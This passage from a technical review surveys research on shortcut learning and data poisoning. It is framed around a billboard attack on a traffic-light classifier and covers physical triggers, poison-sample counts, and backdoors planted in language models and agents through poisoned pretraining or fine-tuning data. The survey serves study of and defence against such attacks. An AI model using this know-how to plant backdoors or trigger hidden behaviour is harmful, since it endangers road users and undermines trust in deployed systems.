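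In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a more extreme result for a small nonlinear network. The true label in their problem depends on whether two inputs are equal, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the cue, matches the label in nearly all the examples. The network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly, little error remains to drive learning of the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the cue agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the cue. The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero. With a fixed share, the researchers have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule as well,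 in a separate group of units, but retains the cue. A lamp's colour is much easier to learn than their rule, so their theorem describes a worse case than traffic lights.

### The cue-precision study

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how a cue's reliability affects real networks. The researchers assigned one texture to each class and added a texture to every image. The match probability is the chance that an image has the texture of its own class; otherwise it gets the texture of another class. With ten classes, a match probability of 10% makes the texture useless as a clue, and 100% makes it perfect. The researchers then ran conflict tests, in which object and texture always belonged to different classes, and recorded how often the network's answer matched the texture's class.

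The first experiments used artificial images of four shapes and four textures. A small convolutional network trained with a highly reliable texture cue scored 89.4% on images that kept the training correlation and 5.6% on images where shape and texture conflicted. When the network trained with random textures first, it scored 87.7% and 81.2%. A small vision transformer trained in the ordinary way scored 100% and 3.8%, so the problem is not limited to convolutional networks.

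The main experiment had two versions, both using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the frozen version, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on fixed features, mostly from large pretrained networks. In the end-to-end version, they trained all the weights of two networks, a small convolutional network and a ResNet18. They then fine-tuned these two networks on images in which texture predicted the class very reliably. The table shows conflict accuracy, averaged over the models.

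| Match probability | Frozen features | End-to-end, before cue-rich fine-tuning | End-to-end, after one epoch of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With frozen features, accuracy on conflict images fell gradually as the texture matched the label more often, then collapsed when the match became perfect, much as the linear example would suggest. End-to-end networks depended on the texture far more at every match probability above 10%. At 75%, their predictions followed the texture in 74.7% of conflict images, compared with 29.3% for the frozen features. Freezing is only part of the difference between the two setups, because the frozen features came largely from networks pretrained to recognise objects on much larger datasets. Patel and colleagues likewise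 found less damage when they retrained a fifth of the weights instead of all of them.

Park and colleagues also tested the classifiers with the texture removed, which the billboard experiment did not do. Among those with frozen features, classifiers trained with a useless texture recognised 65.9% of objects in this test, while those trained with a perfectly predictive one recognised only 35.6%. The perfect cue therefore made them worse at recognising objects even when it was absent. Training on degraded images did not help, as conflict accuracy with frozen features was 5.6% when the texture still predicted the class. This suggests that a network trained on blurred or distant views of a junction could favour the billboard as a cue, provided its pictures stay distinguishable.

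Conflict tests have their own weaknesses. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that a widely used kind, which paints the texture of one class onto the shape of another, often does not fully separate texture from shape. Park and colleagues added a known texture instead, but a strong one partly hides the object. When the texture was useless for predicting the label, conflict accuracy on frozen features fell from 70.4% at the weakest overlay to 52.0% at the strongest, so some of the errors come from poor visibility. Reliability had a much larger effect. When the texture predicted the label perfectly, accuracy was 28.2% at the weakest overlay and 7.8% at the strongest.

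### Fine-tuning in a new city

The last column of the table matters most for the billboard attack. Networks that had learned from images with a useless texture were the most robust before fine-tuning, with a conflict accuracy of 30.5%. After one epoch (a single pass through the data) of cue-rich fine-tuning, this fell to 4.7%, and the networks followed the texture in 82.7% of conflict images. After 48 epochs, all the networks followed it every time. Similarly, if a developer trains a traffic-light classifier on clean data from one city and then fine-tunes it on data from another, the clean data does not protect the classifier against a cue in the second city.

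The collapse may not happen at the same speed with traffic lights. Park and colleagues put their cue in every image, which corresponds to a town with billboards at all its lights. Their lower match probabilities do not correspond to a partly poisoned town, because a mismatched texture contradicts the label, whereas a junction without a billboard has no cue. Their networks also started out weak, with only 30.5% accuracy on ten classes, while the classifier from town A was 99.57% accurate there. In an earlier experiment with textured digits, robustness lasted longer. After one epoch of cue-rich fine-tuning, a small convolutional network that had first trained at a match probability of 25% still had a conflict accuracy of 63.3%, and a network built on attention between patches had 95.4%.

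Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, offer a linear account of what fine-tuning overwrites. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces what the model knew about the kinds of variation present in the new data and leaves the rest alone. Applied to the two-feature example, this shows why it matters how well the old model works in the new town. Suppose the model has no weight on the cue and its score for the new town's lights is only a fraction r of the target. Every fine-tuning image has a cue with b = 4a, and training minimises the squared distance from the target. The shortfall 1 − r then goes mostly to the cue, and on a conflict image the score, as a fraction of the target, becomes

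r − (1 − r) × 15/17

This is negative when r is below 15/32, or about 47%. A model that already read the lights perfectly would have no error left to correct, so it would learn nothing from the cue. The classifier from town A was wrong on about a third of the images from town B, so it had plenty of error left to correct by learning from the billboards. Under the losses that classifiers normally use, some error always remains, so good earlier training would only make the model learn the cue later.

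Experiments on ordinary images also show that fine-tuning can damage earlier abilities. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues trained a model to recognise grey digits, then fine-tuned it on digits whose colour indicated, 95% of the time, whether they were below five. Accuracy on the grey digits fell from 96.8% to 59.0%, though part of this loss may reflect the change of task from naming digits to sorting them into two groups. Fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, on the photo collection ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.33% to 82.83% but lowered its average accuracy on four altered or unusual versions of ImageNet from 59.46% to 57.08%. Among those four, accuracy rose by more than ten points on the version most like the original and fell by more than ten on a set of especially difficult photographs.

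How much of the network is retrained also matters. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that retraining all the weights, rather than only the last layer, gave on average 2% higher accuracy on data like the fine-tuning set but 7% lower accuracy on data unlike it. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the early layers changing while the last layer is still learning, which distorts features that had worked well.

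The number of new images also matters. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied the reverse case, in which the first training was biased and the fine-tuning data could correct it. They pretrained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, then fine-tuned it to detect other attributes. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the earlier training made the results more biased for four of eleven attributes. Removing the difference took around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. By this measure, the 37,200 images from town B should be plenty to overwrite what the network learned in town A, although many of them were nearly identical frames from the same 37 lights.

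## How little exposure is enough?

Three billboards, at 8% of town B's traffic lights, reduced accuracy at those lights from 98% to 77%. Patel and colleagues tried no smaller number, so their experiment does not establish a minimum. Research on rarer cues suggests that much less exposure can have some effect. However, these studies measure exposure in different ways, and most give the attacker powers that a billboard owner lacks.

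### Places, images and scenes

With about 1,000 images per light, the exposure from three billboards looks quite different depending on the unit:

| Unit | Exposure from three billboards |
|---|---|
| Traffic lights in town B | 3 of 37 (8.1%) |
| Images of town B | about 3,000 of 37,200 (8.1%) |
| Images of both towns | about 3,000 of 68,400 (4.4%) |
| Recording time at 60 images a second | about 50 seconds |
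| Combinations of a light and a colour | 9 of 111 |

The first two percentages agree only if every light supplied a similar number of images. In data from real cars they could be far apart, because cars pass some junctions much more often than others. A billboard at one busy junction could appear in a large share of the images even though that junction is a tiny share of the places. The percentage also depends on what else the developer trains on. Adding the images from town A to the fine-tuning data would almost halve it without changing anything on the street.

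The 3,000 images are also far from being 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. At 60 images a second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 17 centimetres between one image and the next, and a car waiting at a red light does not move at all. Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that come in clusters of similar items. If n images come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between images in the same cluster, they are worth about

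n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. For three lights, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 3,000 images to about 30, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to six. Patel and colleagues did not measure this correlation, and the formula concerns the precision of averages rather than the training of networks, so it gives only a rough idea of the difference.

Near-copies still matter in training. In tests by Nagarajan and colleagues, even exact duplicates made networks rely more on a cue. Near-copies add little variety, but three places were enough for the effect to spread to lights that had no billboard in training.

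The experiment cannot show which measure of exposure matters most. The dataset was always the same size, so the number of places, the number of images and both percentages rose together. One way to separate them would be to compare 1,000 images from one junction with 100 images from each of ten.

### One to three images in 50,000

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied cues that appear in only a handful of training images. They cite the example of a face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave any face on a pink background a higher probability of being Blair.

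For their own experiments, the researchers used three standard collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The first two have 60,000 training images each and the third has 50,000. The researchers chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and digitally added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand training images of that class, leaving all the labels correct. Some patterns were small shapes and others were random noise spread over the whole image.

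To measure the effect, they defined a spurious score. Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives to the target class for a test image x, and x′ the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f(x′) − f(x) > ε

where ε is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 here. With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three altered training images, for all three collections and both target classes that they tried. Three images are at most 0.006% of the training set. The networks for CIFAR-10 learned the patterns even though training shifted the images at random, so the pattern did not have to stay in one place.

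A network can have a high spurious score and still classify the images correctly. An image counts towards the score if, for example, the probability of "zero" rises from 1% to 15%, which may not change the network's answer. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on images of other classes with the pattern added. The pattern lowered this accuracy somewhat even for networks trained without it, because a strong pattern obscures the picture. Accuracy on these images began to fall further when around ten to 100 training images were altered, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed.

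Stronger patterns, meaning those that moved an image further in pixel space, tended to have higher average spurious scores. Across the seven patterns, the correlation was 0.91 for the digits, 0.84 for the clothing and 0.98 for the photographs. The researchers' finding for three images therefore applies to a pattern that changes nearly every pixel, whereas a billboard covers only part of the view.

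### Ten ordinary photographs

Another test by Yang and colleagues is closer to the traffic-light attack because it used unaltered photographs with correct labels. The NICO++ dataset contains 55,838 photographs, each with an object class, such as airplane or bear, and one of six contexts, such as autumn, grass or water. The researchers removed all training pictures with a certain context, then put back a few from a single class, so that autumn, for example, might appear only with airplanes. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 (a larger relative of the traffic-light network) that had been pretrained on ImageNet, then counted how many autumn pictures of other objects it classified as airplanes.

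The researchers ran nine such trials, with five repetitions at each number of added pictures. In five of the nine, adding just ten pictures significantly increased the number of these errors. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since nine tests at the usual 5% level would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. Ten pictures are under 0.02% of the training set according to the paper, or about 0.026% if the 55,838 photographs include the 30% held back for testing.

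The other four trials showed no significant effect at ten photographs, so some cues need more exposure than others. A significant rise in errors can also be small. This test shows that a network can begin to connect a natural cue with a class after ten examples, but not that it will follow the cue against clear evidence. The ten photographs showed ten different scenes, whereas ten successive images from a car would show almost the same view. A closer comparison for the billboard would be one photograph of each of ten junctions.

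### Why the effect rises so steeply

Yang and colleagues explain the sensitivity to rare cues with a linear model of two classes. Each image combines a core feature, which differs between the classes, with random variation. A fraction γ of the images in one class also contains the cue. The model learns by minimising the squared difference between its score and the label, which is +1 or −1.

The important quantity is the cue's signal-to-noise ratio R, which is the squared strength of the cue divided by the variance of images without the cue in the same direction. A bright square in a corner that is otherwise always black has a very high R, while the same square among shop windows and headlights has a lower R because similar patches of light already occur there.

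Solving the model's equations for small γ, without regularisation, shows how much the cue adds to the score:

increase = V/(V + I) × γR/(2 + γR)

Here I is the squared strength of the core feature and V is the variance of the images along it. The second factor is zero when no image has the cue, rises in proportion to γ at first, and then levels off near 1. It reaches half its final value at γ = 2/R, which is 2% of the class for R = 100 and 0.02% for R = 10,000. Yang and colleagues call the steep rise a phase transition at γ = 0. The rise is continuous, but for a cue with a high signal-to-noise ratio it happens over such small fractions that it looks like a jump on a graph. They also tried noise and weight decay as remedies because of the ratio.

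The factor V/(V + I) limits the final effect. It is small when the core feature is strong and steady, and close to 1 when that feature is weak or variable. A cue should therefore influence the model more when the lamp is hard to read, as it did in the linear example. The formula describes the best fit to unlimited data, so it doesn't account for training length, which also matters for real networks.

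A billboard's R is hard to guess. A large, bright picture unlike anything else in town would have a high R, but the car's camera records it at many sizes and angles, and ordinary advertising may produce similar patterns of colour next to lights of every colour.

### Trading exposure for strength

If a rarer cue can compensate by being stronger, an attacker needs to know how much stronger it must be. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate this for a dirty-label backdoor. The attacker takes a fraction π of the images in one class, adds a trigger of strength α, and relabels them as the other class. Their budget curve gives the smallest α that achieves a chosen attack success rate at each π. The two classes are the same size, so the poisoned fraction of the whole training set is π/2.

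The result depends on whether the model can learn new features. A linear model with fixed features can only adjust the weight it gives to the trigger's direction, and training makes that weight proportional to πα. A trigger of strength α at test time therefore changes the score in proportion to πα². To keep the effect constant as π shrinks, α has to grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).

Seddik and Seddik then add a unit that squares its input, as a simple stand-in for a network that learns features. Training aligns this unit with the trigger and gives it a weight proportional to πα². At test time, the unit's squared response is proportional to α², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴. To keep that effect constant as π shrinks, α only has to grow in proportion to π^(−1/4).

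The table applies their formulas for small π to a 60% success rate, in a problem where a clean classifier is 93% accurate. It gives the trigger's strength in units of the ordinary variation among images along the trigger's direction.

| Poisoned fraction of the class | Strength without feature learning | Strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 42.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.01% | 135 | 13.8 |

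When the poisoned fraction is a hundred times smaller, the required cue strength is 10 times greater without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times greater with it. If the same curves applied to a billboard, retraining the whole network would make it vulnerable to rarer cues than retraining only the output layer. The partial-retraining results of Patel and colleagues are only loosely consistent with this.

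The experimental support is weaker than the theory. The researchers tested their curves with poisoned fractions between 1% and 36%, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations. For the image collections, they also drew the training points from normal distributions fitted to the images, not from the images themselves. On the MNIST version with 1% poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, whereas the theory predicts no difference, so the two models differed in more than their response to the trigger. In a separate comparison of ordinary neural networks, those that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned fraction tested.

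An attacker on the street could not move very far along these curves. A display has a maximum brightness and size, and once it fills its part of the camera's view with a high-contrast picture, the attacker cannot make the cue any stronger.

### Can one example be enough?

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that under certain conditions a single training example can install a backdoor. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knows all the training data. Here the attacker knows only the number of training examples, a limit on the length of each example as a vector, the training settings and the range of the model's outputs.

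For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction, creates an example of length r in that direction and gives it the desired label. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly every real image. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any training example. The clean data can then pull the weights against the poison with a total force of at most nτR, and the attack works if

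r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where C sets how heavily training counts errors compared with keeping the weights small. As long as the model does not yet classify the poison with a sufficient margin, the poison pulls harder than all the clean data together. Afterwards, the attacker adds a scaled-up copy of the poison to any input, and the model gives the attacker's label.

The required length grows with the size of the dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, so τ would have to be about 0.09. The guarantee then requires a poison about 4,500 times as long as the longest real image, which no picture with a normal range of brightness could reach. This is a worst case, and a much shorter poison worked in the experiments. With CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the real images, though the pattern added at test time was about four times as long. The models gave the attacker's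 label to every test input with the pattern.

If the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data is always zero, such as a pixel that is always black, the clean data does not counteract the poison, and a length above 1/√C is enough however large the dataset is. Extending this result to neural networks requires further assumptions, including very wide layers, no constant (bias) terms and a known limit on how quickly the output can change near the poison. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a person or a filter would detect the poisoned example.

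The theorem shows that an attack does not always need some minimum share of poisoned data. But it has little bearing on a single billboard, because a camera cannot record an arbitrary vector chosen by the attacker, and every image it records also contains a street and a lit lamp.

### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

If a company collects images in hundreds of cities, images of three billboards would make up a minute share of its data. This protects the company if an attack's success depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, but may not if it depends on the absolute number. The largest experiments on this question used language models, which learn to predict text.

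Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most when the researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

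Later studies show that 250 poisoned documents is not a universal threshold. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in AI agents, and 250 documents produced a success rate of zero in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a model issue hidden commands to other software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when these made up 49% of the data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), however, success depended on the percentage instead, and in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) it depended on both the poisoned fraction and the size of the training set.

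Seddik and Seddik offer their budget curve as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned samples, but the curve explains only part of the result. With 20 times as much clean data, their feature-learning model would still need a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, while Souly and colleagues left the trigger unchanged.

Another possible explanation is the number of training steps that include poison. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, and they suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. The fine-tuning in town B used batches of 20 images. With three lights poisoned and the images in random order, about 82% of batches would contain a billboard, or about 1,500 steps in one pass through 37,200 images. Adding clean images spreads the poison over more batches without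 reducing the number of times the network trains on it. If the developer added enough to make the dataset 100 times as large, only 1.6% of batches would contain a billboard, but one pass would include about 3,000 such steps.

This calculation counts images, but nobody has tested whether the right equivalent of a poisoned document is an image, a junction or something else. Clean images also affect training by keeping the network reliant on the lamp.

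### What correct labels change

In the budget curves and the one-poison theorem, the attacker chooses the label, and in the poisoned documents, the attacker writes the response that the model learns. These attacks put a contradiction into the training data. A picture of a three labelled "eight" keeps producing an error that pushes the weights towards the trigger until the model learns it. A correctly labelled picture of a green light beside a billboard contains no such contradiction, and the network can classify it correctly from the lamp alone.

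The difference between poisoning with wrong labels and with correct labels can be calculated in the linear version of Seddik and Seddik's model. Let S be the distance, in standard deviations, from each class centre to the midpoint between the two. The best clean classifier has accuracy Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the cue is rare but very strong. With wrong labels, the model learns to assign the attacker's label to images with the trigger, and accuracy on them falls to 1 − Φ(S + 1/S). With correct labels, the core feature already supplies S²/(1 + S²) of the target score on average, so the cue supplies only the remaining 1/(1 + S²). In a conflict test, where the cue points to the wrong class, accuracy is Φ(S − 1/S).

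| Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger, after wrong labels | Conflict accuracy, after correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 84.1% (S = 1) | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 93.3% (S = 1.5) | 1.5% | 79.8% |
| 97.7% (S = 2) | 0.6% | 93.3% |

A strong enough trigger defeats even a very good classifier when the labels are wrong, but when they are correct, the damage shrinks quickly as the core feature becomes easier to read. In the linear case, exposure trades off against strength in the same way for both kinds of label, because γR in the model of Yang and colleagues is also a fraction multiplied by a squared strength. Neither paper derives the curve for a model that learns features from correct labels.

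The traffic-light network did worse than this calculation suggests. Its clean accuracy of 98.25% corresponds to an S of about 2.1 and a conflict accuracy of about 95%, but Patel and colleagues measured 77% at the three poisoned lights. The comparison is loose, because the network had three classes and could learn features, and the lamps appeared at very different distances.

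## Does it work with real objects and correct labels?

The traffic-light experiment used only computer-generated streets. Studies with real cameras show that everyday objects work well as triggers when the attacker can also falsify labels. The attack often has no measurable effect when the labels are correct and the photographs are unedited.

A billboard owner controls only an object in front of the camera. Most experiments with physical triggers also let the attacker choose the labels. A few keep the labels correct but let the attacker edit the stored images, which also requires access to the dataset.

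### Ordinary accessories with wrong labels

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 535 photographs of ten volunteers without an accessory and 2,670 of them wearing one of seven accessories. They then retrained the last two layers of existing face recognition networks to recognise the volunteers. They added pictures of people wearing one of the accessories to the training data, all labelled as the same target person. These mislabelled pictures, about 140 in total, made up a quarter of the data. The table shows how often three types of network then identified people wearing the accessory in new photographs as the target.

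| Accessory | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Networks trained without the mislabelled pictures scored about 10%, presumably because a tenth of the test pictures showed the target person anyway.

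The researchers found that the earrings were the weakest trigger because of their position. Size does not explain it, since small accessories did about as well as large ones. When the researchers used digital editing to place the same triggers beside the face instead of on it, success fell from 99% to 69% for the earrings, from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses. A billboard also stands beside the core feature, but the traffic-light network received a view of the whole street, in which the lamp could be almost anywhere. The face networks had already learned from large collections of portraits that the useful information is in the middle of the picture, and the researchers retrained only their last layers.

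The attack still worked when the test pictures were blurred, compressed or noisy, especially with the sunglasses and the bandana. It also worked when the attacker could supply pictures of only ten of the 75 people in the dataset. It then succeeded at least 97% of the time with four accessories, 85% with the dots and 68% with the tape.

All these results depend on the wrong labels, which force the network to give the accessory more weight than the face.

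### Triggers in existing photograph collections

Taking thousands of such photographs is slow, so Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (*Natural Backdoor Datasets*, 2022) searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that could serve as triggers. They represented each collection as a graph, with a point for every kind of object and a line between any two that appear in the same pictures. An object with many strong connections is a candidate trigger. For the classes to attack, they chose objects that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another. In Open Images, for example, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards.

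The researchers then trained models on sets of about ten classes from Open Images, with a fifth of the training pictures poisoned. The models gave the attacker's label to 68% of test pictures that contained the trigger, compared with 0% for models without a backdoor. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger was 72%, down from 79%.

The researchers had to relabel the pictures that contained the trigger to get this result. An attacker who can change labels could therefore use ready-made photographs from the public collections, but the jeans did not create a backdoor by themselves. The search also tends to pick objects that appear with many classes. A clean-label attacker could not use these, because they carry little information about any one class and a billboard picture has to go with a single label.

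### Traffic signs, driving models and lanes

Studies of road vision also rely on wrong labels, and they usually add the trigger to the training images digitally. The researchers use a real object only when they test the finished model.

In the 2025 conference paper *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues used chipped paint as a trigger. They drew white specks along the edges of signs in 5% of the training pictures and labelled those pictures as the target class. For the physical test, they imitated the damage on ten real signs and took 1,000 photographs. The networks assigned 91.5% to 93.5% of these photographs to the target class. A coloured filter in front of the camera worked about as well.

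Two other studies used ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. *FRBAT*, a 2026 conference paper by Wu, Liu and colleagues, again changed the labels of 5% of the training pictures. On a real sign in daylight, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time from one or two metres away. At night, from four metres, it succeeded 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the angle. These are short distances for a moving car. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attacked sign detectors and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process and publishes the finished model. This attacker changes the detectors' labels and rewrites the answers the vision-language models learn from.

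*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger that combined graffiti on a wall with a question translated into another language. An image generator added the graffiti to the training pictures, and the attacker supplied the answers. With 2.5% to 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded on average 86.67% of the time against the smaller of two driving models and 90% against the larger.

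The best physical evidence from road vision concerns lane detection, because the researchers tested the poisoned models on vehicles. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one on its side. They added cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images and labelled the lane boundaries in those images as running in the wrong direction. They measured error as the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. On test images with cones, clean models were wrong by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees, while poisoned models were wrong by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average, depending on the type of model. Even 20 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set, caused errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees.

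Han and colleagues also built a "clean-annotation" attack, in which the lane labels match the stored picture. The attacker edits the picture so that a different road, with cones on it, appears when the training software shrinks it to its working size. A person who checks the stored files finds nothing wrong, but the model still trains on wrong labels. This version caused average errors of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees. In an outdoor test, a small unmanned vehicle met the cones on a right-hand bend, turned left and hit the roadside trees.

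The lane study shows that a real object can activate a backdoor in a moving vehicle, but not that the object could have created the backdoor without someone tampering with the files.

### Sunglasses with correct labels

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested attacks in which the labels are correct. They photographed ten volunteers over two months, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven accessories. Their experiments pair two people, a source and a target, and the attacker wants the network to mistake the source for the target whenever the source wears sunglasses.

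As a baseline, the researchers used a "naive attack", in which they added photographs of the target wearing sunglasses to the training set under the target's own name. The network can learn to associate sunglasses with the target without anyone editing a picture or changing a label. This makes the naive attack the closest counterpart, in real photographs, to the bait stage of the billboard attack.

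The main tests used a ResNet50 pretrained on 3.31 million pictures of faces. The table shows the share of pictures of the source wearing sunglasses that the network identified as the target, averaged over ten runs. The percentages in the headings are shares of the target's training pictures. The last column gives results for a different attack, in which the researchers edited the pixels of the target's photographs.

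| Source and target | Naive, 5% | Naive, 10% | Edited pixels, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers 1 and 7 | 35.0% | 81.5% | 100.0% |
| Volunteers 2 and 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| Volunteers 4 and 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| Volunteers 6 and 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Volunteers 9 and 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% |

The naive attack had a 0% success rate for four of the five pairs. This rate counts only pictures that the network assigned to the target, so it would still be 0% if the sunglasses had made the network mistake the source for a third person. Even so, there is no sign that the network learned to treat sunglasses as evidence for the target in these four pairs.

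Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, found a similar weakness with digital patterns on CIFAR-10 photographs. They added an arbitrary pattern to correctly labelled pictures of one class, and it had little effect until about 70% of the class (3,500 pictures) contained it. They explain that the network can learn from the natural features of the class instead of the pattern.

### Why did one pair succeed?

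Volunteers 1 and 7 were a special case because the network confused them even without the attack. With no sunglasses pictures in the training set, it mistook the source wearing sunglasses for the target 26.21% of the time. Dao and colleagues suggest that the target's ordinary glasses looked enough like the sunglasses to have the same effect.

They examined this bias with a target who wore black glasses in most of the training pictures. The paper numbers these volunteers differently from those in the main table, so it is unclear whether they are the same pair. Adding 12 pictures of the target in sunglasses raised success from 26.21% to 75.21% on the ResNet50, and from 15.51% to 54.7% on a VGG16. They then took a training set with 23 such pictures and removed the 34 pictures of the target that the network represented most like the source in sunglasses. Success fell from 61.54% to 5.98%. It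 was 69.96% when they removed 34 pictures at random instead.

The 5.98% is well below the 26.21% the network reached without any sunglasses pictures. The filter must therefore have removed some ordinary pictures that contributed to the confusion. In this case the added photographs strengthened an accidental correlation that was already in the data.

The naive attack's success also depends on the network and the volunteers. In further tests with six pairs at 10%, the success rates on a VGG16 were 98.6%, 63.8%, 42.0%, 4.0% and two zeros. On an Inception-ResNet, the same pairs gave 61.4%, 5.4%, 4.3%, 0.3% and two zeros. Correctly labelled photographs can therefore be enough for the attack to work, but an attacker could not rely on them.

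The most vulnerable pair in these tests was volunteers 3 and 6, and sunglasses made volunteer 3 especially hard to recognise. A clean ResNet50 had a loss of 0.6855 on pictures of volunteer 3 in sunglasses, compared with 0.0038 for volunteer 4. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the network typically gave the right name a probability of about 50% for volunteer 3 and 99.6% for volunteer 4. A map of the image regions that influenced the network suggests a reason for the difference. The network recognised volunteer 3 mainly by the area around the eyes, and volunteer 4 by the right cheek, which sunglasses leave visible.

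### What editing the pixels added

The attack in the last column of the table succeeded at least 97.8% of the time. For this attack, the researchers made small digital changes to correctly labelled photographs of the target without sunglasses. The attacker needs access to the training pictures, photographs of the source wearing the sunglasses, and knowledge of the victim's type of network, none of which a billboard owner has. When the attacker prepared the pictures for one type of network and the victim used another, success for one pair ranged from 1.7% to 91.5%, compared with 96.9% or more when the types matched.

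Editing also worked less well when the object left the core feature visible. In a test with animals, Dao and colleagues tried to use a tennis ball to make the network mistake a cat for one of five other animals. With the same share of edited pictures and the same limit on the changes, the attack succeeded between 10.3% and 36.3% of the time. They suggest that the ball is a minor detail that cannot outweigh the cat's own features, while sunglasses cover parts of the face that the network uses. They report no naive result for animals, apparently because they had photographed the objects only with cats.

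Zeng and colleagues also built a strong clean-label attack by editing pixels. They calculated a pattern from pictures of the target class and added it to 0.05% of the training pictures in Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The trained network then assigned 85.81% of test pictures with the pattern to the target class. They also demonstrated a physical version of the pattern, but Dao and colleagues object that the paper describes that experiment in too little detail to judge it.

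### Why might a billboard work where sunglasses failed?

The two experiments put cues in similar shares of the training images, but in very different numbers of them. Three billboards appeared in about 8% of the images of each colour, or about 1,000 images per colour. The naive sunglasses attack used 5% and 10% of a volunteer's pictures, or about 12 and 23 photographs. Accuracy at the lights with billboards fell from 98% to 77%, while the sunglasses had no effect on four of the five pairs. It is unclear how much the larger number of images helped the billboard attack, because those images were largely near-copies from three junctions.

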